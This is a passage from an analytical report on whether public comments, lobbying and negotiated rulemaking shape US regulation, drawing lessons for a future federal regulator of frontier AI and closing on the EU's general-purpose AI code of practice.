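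Among the comments they answered, agencies agreed with 25 percent, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. To see whether the final rules reflected this agreement, Spangher and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a related provision that the agency had modified or added after the proposal. In 13.8 percent of the pairs, the final rule used specific wording from the comment, and in another 15.8 percent it met the commenter's concern in the agency's own words. In 35.4 percent, the agency went against the comment. Agencies borrowed wording more often when they added a provision (26 percent) than when they modified one (about 11 percent).

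In one of these cases, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed restricted airspace that the government could activate on any weekday with seven days' notice. A commenter pointed out that the airspace would be in use on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited its use to 36 days a year. Commenters could raise similar points about many details of an AI rule, such as how many days a developer has to report an incident or how many attempts testers must make to get past a safeguard.

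But the wording figures leave out most of what happened to the proposals. The sample contains no provisions that agencies left unchanged, so the share of all comments that changed a rule's wording must be much lower than 13.8 percent. It also contains no deletions. In rulemakings where both the proposed and final versions were available, agencies modified 12,466 provisions and dropped 70,279. If a developer persuaded a regulator to drop a test, there would be no new wording to compare with the developer's comment. Dropping requirements was the most common way EPA weakened its air toxics rules.

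Researchers disagree on how much of a typical proposal survives. Spangher and colleagues found that 57 percent of proposed provisions reached the final rule in some form. Andrew Leahey, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, also split rules into separate obligations, using a collection of more than 520,000 *Federal Register* documents, and found that only about a third survived. Different ways of matching proposed text to final text could explain the gap. Neither count shows why a provision disappeared, which could have been because of a comment, White House review or a new administration.

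In Love's sample, about a third of citations came with a change in the text. In the newer dataset, agencies agreed at least partly with 36 percent of the comments they answered. These figures measure different things, but both suggest that a comment good enough to get an answer has a fair chance of changing something, though more often it changes nothing.

### Mass campaigns

Individuals wrote about 7.7 million of the 8.3 million comments that Spangher and colleagues could analyze. Advocacy groups sent about 287,000, and industry sent about 164,000, or 2 percent of the total. Many individuals submitted text written by an advocacy group or trade association, with few or no changes. The largest such campaign in the data produced about 98,000 nearly identical comments on the Interior Department's 2017 review of national monuments. The net neutrality repeal drew about 25 million submissions.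 Most came from organized campaigns, and at least some were automated or carried the names of people who had not sent them.

Software can easily merge duplicate comments. Spangher and colleagues reduced 10.8 million comments to 7.9 million distinct ones by grouping texts that shared most of their phrases. The 424 largest groups contained a fifth of all the comments. But a campaign can evade this method by reordering sentences or swapping in synonyms, so the number of independent comments is probably below 7.9 million.

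*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) summarizes research that found a huge gap between how individuals and well-funded organizations comment. Individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while the organizations send enormous ones that seem intended to fill the record for a later lawsuit. Both give officials more to read, but only the organizations' comments are likely to raise points that an agency must answer.

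In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns that EPA received between 2012 and 2016. The campaigns targeted just 21 proposed rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), written by one of the researchers. Tran and colleagues cite *Lost in the Flood* as evidence that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

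A comment campaign might still influence a rule through Congress. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord used text analysis to identify which groups were lobbying together, then checked a random sample of rules by hand to see which coalitions got what they wanted. Members of Congress were more involved when campaigns were larger, and coalitions with more legislators on their side were more likely to win. Judge-Lord concludes that campaigns most likely influence agencies by attracting legislators' attention. This is hard to confirm, because a controversial rule would attract both letters and legislators anyway.

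A campaign for stricter AI rules could therefore be worth running even if it taught Commerce Department officials nothing new. But it would be a poor way to fix a technical flaw in a test. Even if fifty thousand people tell a regulator that they are worried about biological weapons, someone still has to show that the proposed test misses a dangerous model.

### Comments written by language models

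Comments written by language models are neither copies nor independent opinions. Spangher and colleagues did not try to detect such comments in their data, but they did test whether models can predict what the public would say. For each of 558 real proposals, they gave a model the list of provisions and had it predict the points commenters would make. Another model then compared these predictions with the actual comments.

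Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a point that a human commenter had made, but 65 to 82 percent of their styles of argument and writing matched something in the real comments. The models addressed 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, while human commenters addressed 46 percent and concentrated on a few. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini recommended a change, it usually proposed adjusting a provision. It opposed provisions outright in 5 percent of its points, compared with 30 percent for people, and it almost never argued from experience.

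Most models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labor unions. Telling a model to write as a union changed its tone and stance but added few of the arguments real unions make. Giving GPT-5 facts from other comments helped more, raising its share of matching points from 18 to 25 percent. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and the researchers ran it at a low reasoning setting, so current models would probably do better.

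The findings give agencies reason to be cautious about using AI to predict or summarize comments. At least seven agencies already report using AI tools to help analyze them. A model that favors procedural and economic arguments could give officials a fluent summary that omits a nurse's account of what went wrong on her ward. The findings are more encouraging for outsiders. A small laboratory that already has test results mainly needs help reading a long proposal and writing in the form officials expect, which the models did well.

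### Why a majority of comments does not prove capture

Comment counts are poor evidence of who controls an agency because they can support almost any conclusion. Industry sent 81 percent of the comments on the air toxics rules but only 2 percent of those in the much larger dataset. By that measure, industry would control EPA's air toxics office, and the writers of form letters would control most of the rest of the government. Boat builders also have a more obvious reason than most people to comment on a rule about boat building.

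The topics of comments are not much better evidence of influence. Spangher and colleagues say that their data confirm Wagner's theory at scale, because industry's comments concentrate on costs (63 percent) and law firms' comments on legal questions (67 percent), the subjects agencies have to address. But companies know their own costs and would probably write about them whether or not the agency gave in. Labor unions wrote mostly about safety and jobs for the same reason.

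The finding that 83 percent of significant changes weakened EPA's rules has several possible explanations. EPA may have made mistakes that companies were best placed to notice, such as a limit that no working plant could meet. It may have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to retreat. Or it may have given in to avoid lawsuits. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what EPA would have written on its own. Wagner and colleagues say there was no way to find out, because companies got involved well before EPA wrote its first draft.

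Coglianese interviewed a corporate official who had spent about nine months preparing a draft regulation for EPA, with a justification and technical data. The company sent the 300-page document before the agency had really started work, and the official said it had "a tremendous impact". A federal appeals court held in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) that material agencies receive before proposing a rule generally doesn't have to go in a public file. The new dataset starts with the published proposal, so it could show little industry objection to a rule that a company had largely written.

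The same early contact can also make a rule better. An EPA official told Coglianese that staff would write "ridiculous" rules if they worked alone from textbooks, because they did not fully understand what they were regulating. Agency staff regulating frontier AI would face much the same problem if they wrote a test for model escape without talking to anyone who had run one. Carpenter warns that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. Equally, a rule that industry complains about may still be weaker than it should be.

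Better evidence would have to account for the quality of the requests. Suppose developers send an AI regulator 32 requests to loosen a testing rule and outsiders send 8 to tighten it. The regulator grants 20 of the developers' requests and 3 of the outsiders'. Independent reviewers then grade the evidence behind every request without knowing who sent it.

| | Developers' requests to loosen | Outsiders' requests to tighten |
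|---|---|---|
| Sent | 32 | 8 |
| Granted | 20 | 3 |
| Well supported, if the regulator followed the evidence | 20 | 3 |
| Well supported, if the regulator favored developers | 8 | 6 |

In both cases 20 of the 23 changes loosen the rule, so counting the changes would not distinguish them. But if only 8 of the developers' requests were well supported, the regulator granted at least 12 weak ones and refused at least 3 good ones from outsiders. If this happened over several revisions, that would be strong evidence of regulatory capture, especially if models that passed the looser tests later caused incidents that the stricter tests would have caught.

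In *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, Costa, Desmarais and Hird compared the research that EPA cited in its analysis of a major rule before and after the comment period. They also used the similarity between comments and cited studies to look for the influence of different groups. Tran and colleagues cite a study of comments on tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters on research that had not been peer reviewed or whose authors had conflicts of interest.

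An AI regulator could make such studies much easier with little extra work. It could log every meeting with a developer from the day work on a rule begins, and keep each draft with a note of who suggested the changes. When it publishes the final rule, it could release these records with trade secrets removed. Researchers could then see whether a weak clause was in the staff's first draft or appeared after a meeting.

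Grading requests by their evidence would still favor whoever can produce it. A developer can run a proposed test on an unreleased model thousands of times and report that the test raises too many false alarms. A university laboratory without access to the model cannot do that, so its objection would look weaker to the reviewers even if it was right. The regulator would need to run some of the tests itself, or give outside researchers enough access to repeat them, before it could treat the better-documented request as the better one.

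## Who supplies the evidence in federal AI dockets

Tran and colleagues classified the sources that commenters cited in federal dockets on AI and found that businesses cited fewer than every other kind of organization. One might have expected developers to supply most of the evidence, since they can run tests that a university laboratory cannot.

### From 13,698 comments to 2,664

The researchers searched the *Federal Register* for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model" and found 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that were clearly about AI and had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. They also used the Freedom of Information Act to request 146 comments that the government had not published.

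The 40 dockets contained 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 of them for being shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the dropped comments, and nearly all the rest were form letters. The researchers also removed longer campaign letters, files without readable text, and attachments such as news articles. That left 2,664 comments, fewer than one in five.

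The researchers sorted the commenters into businesses, trade associations and coalitions, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and individuals, using language models for much of the work. One model assigned each organization an industry code. It got 84 of 100 right in a test, so the researchers kept only the codes assigned with high confidence. Another model extracted the citations and scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect, against about 100 comments that people had marked up by hand. The researchers then divided the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They checked 623 of the classifications made by a model, and 620 were right.

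The industry codes were the weakest step. If the errors were random, they probably made the groups look more alike than they are.

### What each group cites

Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how often other organizations cited each kind of source, as a multiple of the business rate.

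| Compared with businesses (= 1) | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |

\* The difference from businesses could be due to chance.

Individuals cited 38 percent fewer sources than businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites. They cited research articles 83 percent less often than websites, and legal sources 94 percent less often.

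Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, though they often represent the same firms. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work. Agencies read comments from both, so industry as a whole supplies more documented evidence than the figures for businesses alone indicate.

The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health comments. They found no reliable difference between the groups. About 56 percent of 779 commenters cited their own organization, but 38 of them made 55 percent of these citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

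In Tran and colleagues' data, about 40 percent of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses. This contradicts the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it was preprints, papers that have not yet gone through peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. Preprints made up 42 percent of all the research cited, so an AI regulator that ignored them would miss much of the recent evidence.

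### What a citation count misses

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. That is a reasonable reading of their data, but citations measure information capture only indirectly. Wagner's theory concerns the volume and complexity of what firms submit, and a developer's most powerful evidence may have no published source to cite.

A developer might write that a proposed test raised a false alarm on 30 of 40 harmless models in its own trials. That claim could persuade a regulator to drop the test, even though it cites nothing and nobody outside the company could check it. A university without access to those models would have to rely on published research, so it would cite more. Some of the citation gap between universities and businesses may therefore reflect developers' access to private evidence.

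The researchers did not study why commenters cited a source or whether officials took notice. They also could not tell what the cited websites contained, and a company's technical report may count as a website. Most of the dockets asked for views and did not end in binding rules, so there was usually no final rule to compare with the comments. One of the statistical models covers only 26 of the 40 dockets, possibly because the other 14 had no comment long enough to keep.

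If firms expected to fight a binding rule on frontier models in court, they might send much longer and more technical comments than they do in reply to a general request for ideas.

Dropping short comments also removed most of what individuals wrote. Some of it was campaign mail, such as letters from artists who feared that AI would take their clients. But Spangher and colleagues classed nearly one in ten individuals' comments across all federal rules as technical, so the filter may also have removed some experts who wrote briefly.

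### Influence outside the docket

Comments are only one way to influence an agency. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often, and one that hardly came up.

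| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing critics outside the industry as out of date |
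| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending many comments on a voluntary federal risk framework |

Information overload is the tactic closest to Wagner's theory, and only one interviewee raised it. That fits the low citation counts in business comments. Companies may gain more by framing the problem early and keeping information to themselves than by overwhelming officials with it. But companies also had little reason to overload officials in early 2024, because no agency was enforcing binding rules on general-purpose AI.

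Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that industry would get weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* they call the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law. The interviews cannot settle the disagreement, because Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random and showed them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers.

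Newer evidence comes from lobbying disclosures. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady 2026), a report for Public Citizen, counts 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings.

The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles even once, so many of them spent most of their time on other subjects. But it may miss lobbyists who described their work in more general terms, such as "energy infrastructure". Software companies accounted for less than a third of the corporate lobbying, and much of the rest came from industries such as health care and finance.

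OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the news arm of the watchdog group POGO. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO notes that the companies disagree about regulation and that some favor more oversight, so higher spending does not always mean more pressure for weaker rules.

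These totals do not show how much of the effort went to agencies. Lobbyists seem to target whichever institution holds power. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026) reports that they concentrated on the White House for more than a year, then planned to turn to Congress after the administration published a policy framework in March. If Congress created a regulator in the Commerce Department, many would probably turn there next.

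Some efforts to influence agencies do not appear in lobbying data. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees a regional electricity market that is important to data centers. Tanglis and O'Grady report that a consulting firm run by a former FERC chairman represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in that market's consultations with interested parties. An AI regulator that logged its contacts with developers would need to include consultants who never register as lobbyists.

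### What only the developers know

Dickinson argues that regulators of new technology often lack the necessary expertise and resources, so they turn to the industry they regulate for guidance. He offers this as a reason to pass fewer new laws. Courts would have a similar problem in a negligence case about a frontier model, although a judge could order the developer to hand over documents.

Knowledge is more concentrated in frontier AI than in most industries. A handful of companies have the unreleased models, the records of what went wrong during testing and use, and many of the people who know how to test such systems. When EPA set limits on toxic air pollution, by contrast, it could compare many plants in an industry.

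The companies also choose what to publish. One of the experts told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, even though other companies were still releasing some of the same information. Universities usually lack the computing power to study large models without a company's help. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more figures than anyone else. A rulemaking on test methods would be that kind of argument.

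Anyone can prompt a released model, so a small outside laboratory can find a dangerous answer that the developer missed. But it usually cannot test the model with its safeguards removed, examine models that the developer uses only internally, or see how often users have reported a problem. Competitors may expose one another's weak claims in a docket, but they have less reason to do so when a rule would burden them all.

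### Getting the evidence into the open

Requiring developers to report incidents and test results would give officials facts that developers could otherwise withhold. The government can collect such facts quickly when it has the authority, as the Commerce Department did in its 2024 survey of developers.

But disclosure does not make a regulator independent. EPA could demand information from companies, yet most of its significant changes to the air toxics rules weakened them. Wei and colleagues write that reporting requirements could help officials verify what industry tells them, which is plausible, but their interviews did not test it. The public also needs to see some of the data. If a regulator based a test on secret incident reports, a university could not point out a mistake in them. Publishing the number and type of incidents, without company names, would reveal few trade secrets.

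**Government testing.** If a developer claimed 30 false alarms on 40 harmless models, a regulator with access to the models could run the test itself. Officials would then have a result they could defend in court, instead of the developer's word. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testing agreements with five developers, but they are voluntary, and an AI statute could make access compulsory. No study here compares rules written with and without such testing, so the case for it rests mainly on the clear problem of relying on developers' own claims.

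Government testing may also be easier to enact than strict rules. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a forum post, describes frontier companies as opposing strong regulation to varying degrees while supporting more government capacity. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. The experts may have recognized bad ideas, but some companies also pay for such positions in Congress. An AI regulator should pay its testers from public funds, though it would still need to hire some people from the industry.

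Citation counts show that universities and civil society groups already bring more research to AI dockets than businesses do. Funding these outside experts would not be enough on its own, because they mostly lack access to the models. They are not neutral either, since they made up more than half of the 38 commenters who cited their own work most. Many academics also depend on the companies. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of corporate critics at an AI ethics conference whether they had ever had ties to Google DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

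The timing of the funding matters too, because outsiders often arrive late, as public interest groups did with EPA's air toxics rules. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues called the very early stage, before officials have a draft, potentially the most important. A regulator can also change who takes part by how it asks for comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared government consultations on AI in three countries, found large differences in who responded and linked them partly to outreach and consultation design.

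An AI regulator could pay two or three laboratories to try out possible tests before it drafts a rule, give them access to the models, and publish their results with the proposal. Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation can slow policy, but the laboratories could work while officials draft the rule.

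## How negotiated rulemaking has performed

Negotiated rulemaking gives outsiders seats on a committee before a draft exists. It is meant to involve them earlier, since agencies have often settled the main questions before outsiders can take part. Congress endorsed the method in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, hoping for quicker rules and fewer lawsuits. Scholars have argued since 1997 about whether it achieves either.

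### Getting a committee together

The agency head must first decide that a committee would serve the public interest. The Act's test centers on whether few identifiable interests are affected and whether a balanced committee has a real chance of agreeing in time. The agency head must also consider whether a rule is needed, whether the members would bargain in good faith, whether the talks would unreasonably delay the rule, and whether the agency has enough money and staff. The agency can hire a neutral "convener" to find out who is affected and whether they would take part.

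The agency then publishes a notice that names the proposed members, and anyone who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to ask for a seat. Courts generally cannot review the agency's choice of members. The committee meets in public, often under a neutral facilitator. If the members fail to agree, the agency writes the proposal alone.

Negotiators have no guarantee that an agency will follow their agreement. In 1996 companies that service student loans tried to hold the Education Department to an official's promise that it would follow the negotiators' consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise, which Judge Richard Posner said sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated" (quoted in Schuck and Kochevar 2014, *Reg Neg Redux*). So a frontier developer that gave way on one test in return for a concession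 on another could later lose the concession.

### How long negotiated rules took

The Federal Aviation Administration convened the first negotiated rulemaking committee in 1983. Using announcements in the *Federal Register*, Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, counted 67 negotiated rulemakings from that one through the end of 1996. Of these, 35 had led to final rules, 13 had been abandoned and 19 still had rules pending. Agencies published about 47,600 final rules of all kinds in the same years.

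For each finished rule, he measured the time from the notice announcing the committee to publication of the final rule. The average was 835 days and the median 651. The quickest rule, which governed when drawbridges over the Chicago River open, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years, and one party walked out of the talks.

Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong timed 150 of EPA's more substantial rules from the late 1980s and found that four negotiated ones took eleven months less on average than ordinary rules. The Clinton administration used that result to promote negotiated rulemaking. Coglianese repeated the comparison with all of EPA's negotiated rules.

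| EPA rules | Number | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial rules of all kinds | 150 | 1,108 | 872 |
| Negotiated, in the first study | 4 | 778 | 868 |
| Negotiated, all those finished by 1996 | 12 | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same 12 plus 3 unfinished rules, treated as finished at the end of 1996 | 15 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The eleven-month difference falls to about three months when all twelve finished rules are counted, and disappears when the unfinished ones are included. Even the three-month difference is doubtful, because Kerwin and Furlong started counting when a rule entered EPA's internal tracking system, while Coglianese started at the public notice. For the four rules that both methods covered, Coglianese's average was more than four months shorter. However, the median for the twelve finished rules is still about three months below the median for ordinary rules, and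 twelve rules are too few to settle much.

A 1999 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that negotiation had "no discernible effect" on the time between the proposed and final rule. One would expect an early agreement to help most at this stage, since it should leave the parties less to dispute.

### Lawsuits over agreed rules

Members of Congress who backed the Act kept hearing that opponents challenged 80 percent of EPA's rules in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of EPA, and found that it rested on a rough guess. He counted 1,568 rules that EPA issued from 1987 to 1991 and 411 cases against the agency in the appeals courts, a rate of 26 percent. For significant rules under two major statutes, on air pollution and hazardous waste, the rate was 35 percent. But opponents had challenged six of EPA's twelve finished negotiated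 rules, or half.

Six of the twelve negotiated rules drew suits, but twelve rules are too few for a reliable percentage. If negotiated rules drew suits at the ordinary 35 percent rate, six or more of the twelve would draw them by chance about one time in five, so these figures do not show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. They do make it hard to believe the Clinton administration's claim that negotiation had cut the rate to 20 percent, because at that rate six or more would draw suits only about one time in fifty.

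Some of the plaintiffs had taken part in the negotiations. An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools, then sued over the final rule and lost. Other plaintiffs had no representative on the committee that negotiated the rule. The committee on cleaner gasoline included oil companies, carmakers and environmental groups, and the *New York Times* praised its agreement as a model. But the final rule also made trucking companies liable if the fuel they carried failed the standard, and their trade association sued. Three chemical trade associations sued over a rule on furniture coatings because the furniture makers and environmental groups had agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern".

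A committee on frontier AI could easily repeat this mistake. Developers and safety groups might agree that whoever hosts a model must report signs of misuse, even though the cloud companies that host models had no seat on the committee and would first learn of the requirement from the *Federal Register*.

The rule on leaks from chemical plants went wrong in a different way. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had known during the talks that the chemical companies were overlooking the requirements for compressors. The companies noticed later, sued, and got changes in a settlement.

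### Harter's objections and the replies

Philip Harter, a lawyer whose 1982 report turned negotiated rulemaking into a workable procedure, rejected nearly all of this. By his recalculation, negotiation cut EPA's rulemaking time by about 32 percent, according to Freeman and Langbein (2000) in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*. He also argued his case in a panel discussion transcribed in FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that none of the criticisms undercut his findings and that Harter had disregarded basic standards for empirical research.

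Part of the dispute is about when to stop counting the time a rule takes. Harter's favorite example is the gasoline rule. The committee agreed on it in five months, and EPA published the standard about six months after the committee finished. Harter says it did not matter that the final rule came years later, because refiners could already start planning. That is a fair point about gasoline. But if the count for negotiated rules ends when industry learns what is coming, it has to end there for ordinary rules too, and industry can often learn most of what it needs to know from a published proposal. Ending the count early would also be wrong for a safety rule that some developers dislike, because reluctant developers would have no duty until the final rule took effect, even if cooperative ones started work on the day of the agreement.

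Harter also objected that Coglianese had treated an abandoned negotiation as if EPA had completed it. Leaving out abandoned negotiations gives a better estimate of how long a successful one takes, but that estimate is a poor guide for an official choosing a procedure, who cannot know in advance whether the talks will fail.

Other delays came from outside the negotiations. The rule on chemical leaks took five years partly because Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act after the talks ended and EPA folded the agreed text into a much larger rule. Coglianese accepts this but answers that new statutes also interrupt ordinary rulemakings.

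Harter argues that the Clean Air Act gives challengers only a short time to file lawsuits, so companies sue to protect their position while they work out the details. But companies file protective suits against ordinary rules too, so the habit cannot explain a higher rate for negotiated ones. He also says that no court has reviewed the substance of a rule that matched what the committee agreed. This is a better argument because it attributes the suits to agencies changing the deal. Still, the furniture coatings suit challenged a list that the negotiators had agreed on. It was in settlement talks when Coglianese wrote, so no court had ruled on it.

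The disagreement between Harter and Coglianese that is hardest to resolve is over which rules agencies choose to negotiate. According to Harter, agencies pick the ones they can't otherwise finish, and the committee works out a "truce in a war of attrition". The aviation agency had tried for 20 years to revise the limits on pilots' working hours before it turned to a committee. If he is right, it would be an achievement for negotiated rules just to match the speed of ordinary ones. Coglianese thinks EPA mostly chose rules that affected a limited number of parties, sometimes a single industry. EPA classed 33 percent of its negotiated rules as major, compared with 29 percent of the substantial rules that Kerwin and Furlong studied, which gives little support to either view. Nobody knows how long the same rules would have taken without a committee.

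Coglianese has the stronger argument about time and lawsuits, at least against supporters' promises of large reductions in both. Harter's remaining claim was that negotiation produces better rules, but Coglianese replied that Harter had offered no credible evidence for it.

### What the participants thought

The best evidence on that claim comes from Kerwin and Laura Langbein, who interviewed about 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and later compared them with participants in six ordinary ones. Freeman and Langbein present the results and argue that scholars had been measuring the wrong things.

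Negotiators reported learning more than participants in ordinary rulemakings, thought more highly of the rules and were more satisfied. They rated the process 2.1 on average, on a scale from -5 to +5. They named other participants as a source of learning almost four times as often as they named EPA. Learning from each other is an advantage over a docket, where each side writes to the agency and may never have to answer the others. Participants in both kinds of rulemaking thought EPA and big business had the most influence, and the agency seemed about equally responsive in both.

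Small groups had a harder time. Among environmental groups, 42 percent of respondents found it difficult to decide whether to take part, compared with 23 percent in business. No environmental representative reported having all the information needed, while business respondents reported having it in 70 percent of their answers. When information never came out, the most common explanation was that someone had it and did not share it. A safety group negotiating with frontier developers would probably report the same problems.

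Harter says that agencies that have tracked their spending found negotiation half as expensive as ordinary rulemaking. But Schuck and Kochevar cite a finding by Langbein and Kerwin that participants in negotiated rulemakings spend nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as participants in ordinary ones. Both could be true if negotiation shifts work from the agency to the participants. That would suit a short-staffed AI office and a company with a large policy team, but not a university laboratory. The agency's savings are also uncertain, since EPA conceded that its own data on net savings were inconclusive.

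Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation makes rules more legitimate, and that this matters more than saving time. They define legitimacy narrowly, as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it. Coglianese objects that a rule can satisfy every negotiator and still serve the public badly. Participants might also be more satisfied because of the effort they invested. Freeman and Langbein call this plausible but largely irrelevant, because the rule is more acceptable to participants either way. That may be good enough for a dispute among neighbors over a dam, but for a rule on whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the negotiators' opinion is only weak evidence that the rule works.

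The interviews should also be treated with caution. Langbein helped run the study that the article defends, and EPA supported the research. Seven of the eight negotiations had succeeded, and the researchers dropped the contentious farmworker case because they had trouble finding the people involved. An early draft of the comparison found no significant difference in whether people thought taking part had been worth the cost. For negotiated rules, 85 percent said it was at least worth it, compared with 76 percent for ordinary rules.

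### Why agencies stopped using it

*Reg Neg Redux*, by Schuck and Kochevar, extends Jeffrey Lubbers's count of the negotiated rulemaking committees that agencies announced. Schuck had proposed something close to negotiated rulemaking in 1979, so the paper is partly a look back at his own idea.

| Period | Committees announced | Per year | Required by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1999 | 63 | 7 | 37% |
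| 2000–2007 | 22 | about 3 | 68% |
| December 2007–April 2013 | 13 | about 2.4 | 85% |

Agencies that had a choice had nearly stopped negotiating rules. According to Harter, EPA, once the most enthusiastic agency, negotiated none under President Clinton, although Clinton had told agencies to use the process more. Lubbers gives several reasons for the decline. In 1995 Congress closed the Administrative Conference, a small agency that had promoted negotiations and helped pay for them (it reopened in 2010). Committees cost a lot at the start, and White House reviewers and academics lost interest. Agencies also found they could get much of the same information from workshops and public meetings, without having to seek a consensus.

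After a White House lawyer called negotiation cumbersome, Harter pointed out in reply that disuse does not prove a method is bad. It may only mean that officials dislike sharing control. But an AI regulator that relied on negotiation would be reviving a procedure that few federal officials now have much experience with.

Schuck and Kochevar think negotiated rulemaking works when the parties are few, easy to identify and have something to trade. Their example of success, which involved a license rather than a rule, is the relicensing of four dams on a river in Maine. A paper company, environmental groups and officials met for three years, and the company made specific promises about the surrounding land. Their example of failure is the negotiation over school standards required by the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. The seats went to representatives of business, parents, migrant children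 and others, few of whom had anything definite to exchange. Several advocacy groups and a parent sued over the choice of negotiators and lost because they had no standing.

### The Education Department's compulsory talks

The Education Department still negotiates regularly because, since 1998, the law has required it to use negotiated rulemaking for student aid rules unless it finds this impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

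In 2025 the Department of Education wanted to stop forgiving the loans of public service workers whose employers it considered to be engaged in illegal activities. A negotiating committee met from June 30 to July 2 and did not reach consensus. The department published its own proposal in August and the final rule on October 31, and states and cities sued within days. The rule took only four months from the first meeting, but negotiation contributed little to it.

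The next committee met in the fall to carry out new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and on November 6 it reached consensus on which degrees count as "professional" and so qualify for the higher limit of $50,000 a year. The list left out nursing, and nursing organizations protested loudly once the news spread. Committee seats had gone to broad categories such as types of college, borrowers and state officials, so individual professions had no representatives of their own. Another committee agreed in December 2025 and January 2026 on rules for short job-training programs and for colleges whose graduates earn too little.

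Negotiators in the department's recent talks have agreed within weeks, far faster than the committees of the 1980s. But their consensus is hard to interpret, because the department normally proposes any text that all the negotiators accept and can otherwise write whatever the statute allows. A borrower's representative who dislikes the text may accept it because the department's own version would be worse. Congress had also settled many of the big questions and set dates for the changes to take effect. Negotiators could probably agree quickly under an equally detailed AI statute, though they would have less to decide.

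### Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The closest thing to a negotiated rule for frontier AI is the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and extra duties where a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The code fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it has a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act.

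The European Commission's AI Office opened the process on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments, about 40 times the normal limit for an American committee. Nobody expected them to vote on a text. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired working groups, collected comments and wrote the drafts, which they published in November, December and March. The code came out on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after its May 2 deadline and just over nine months after the opening meeting.

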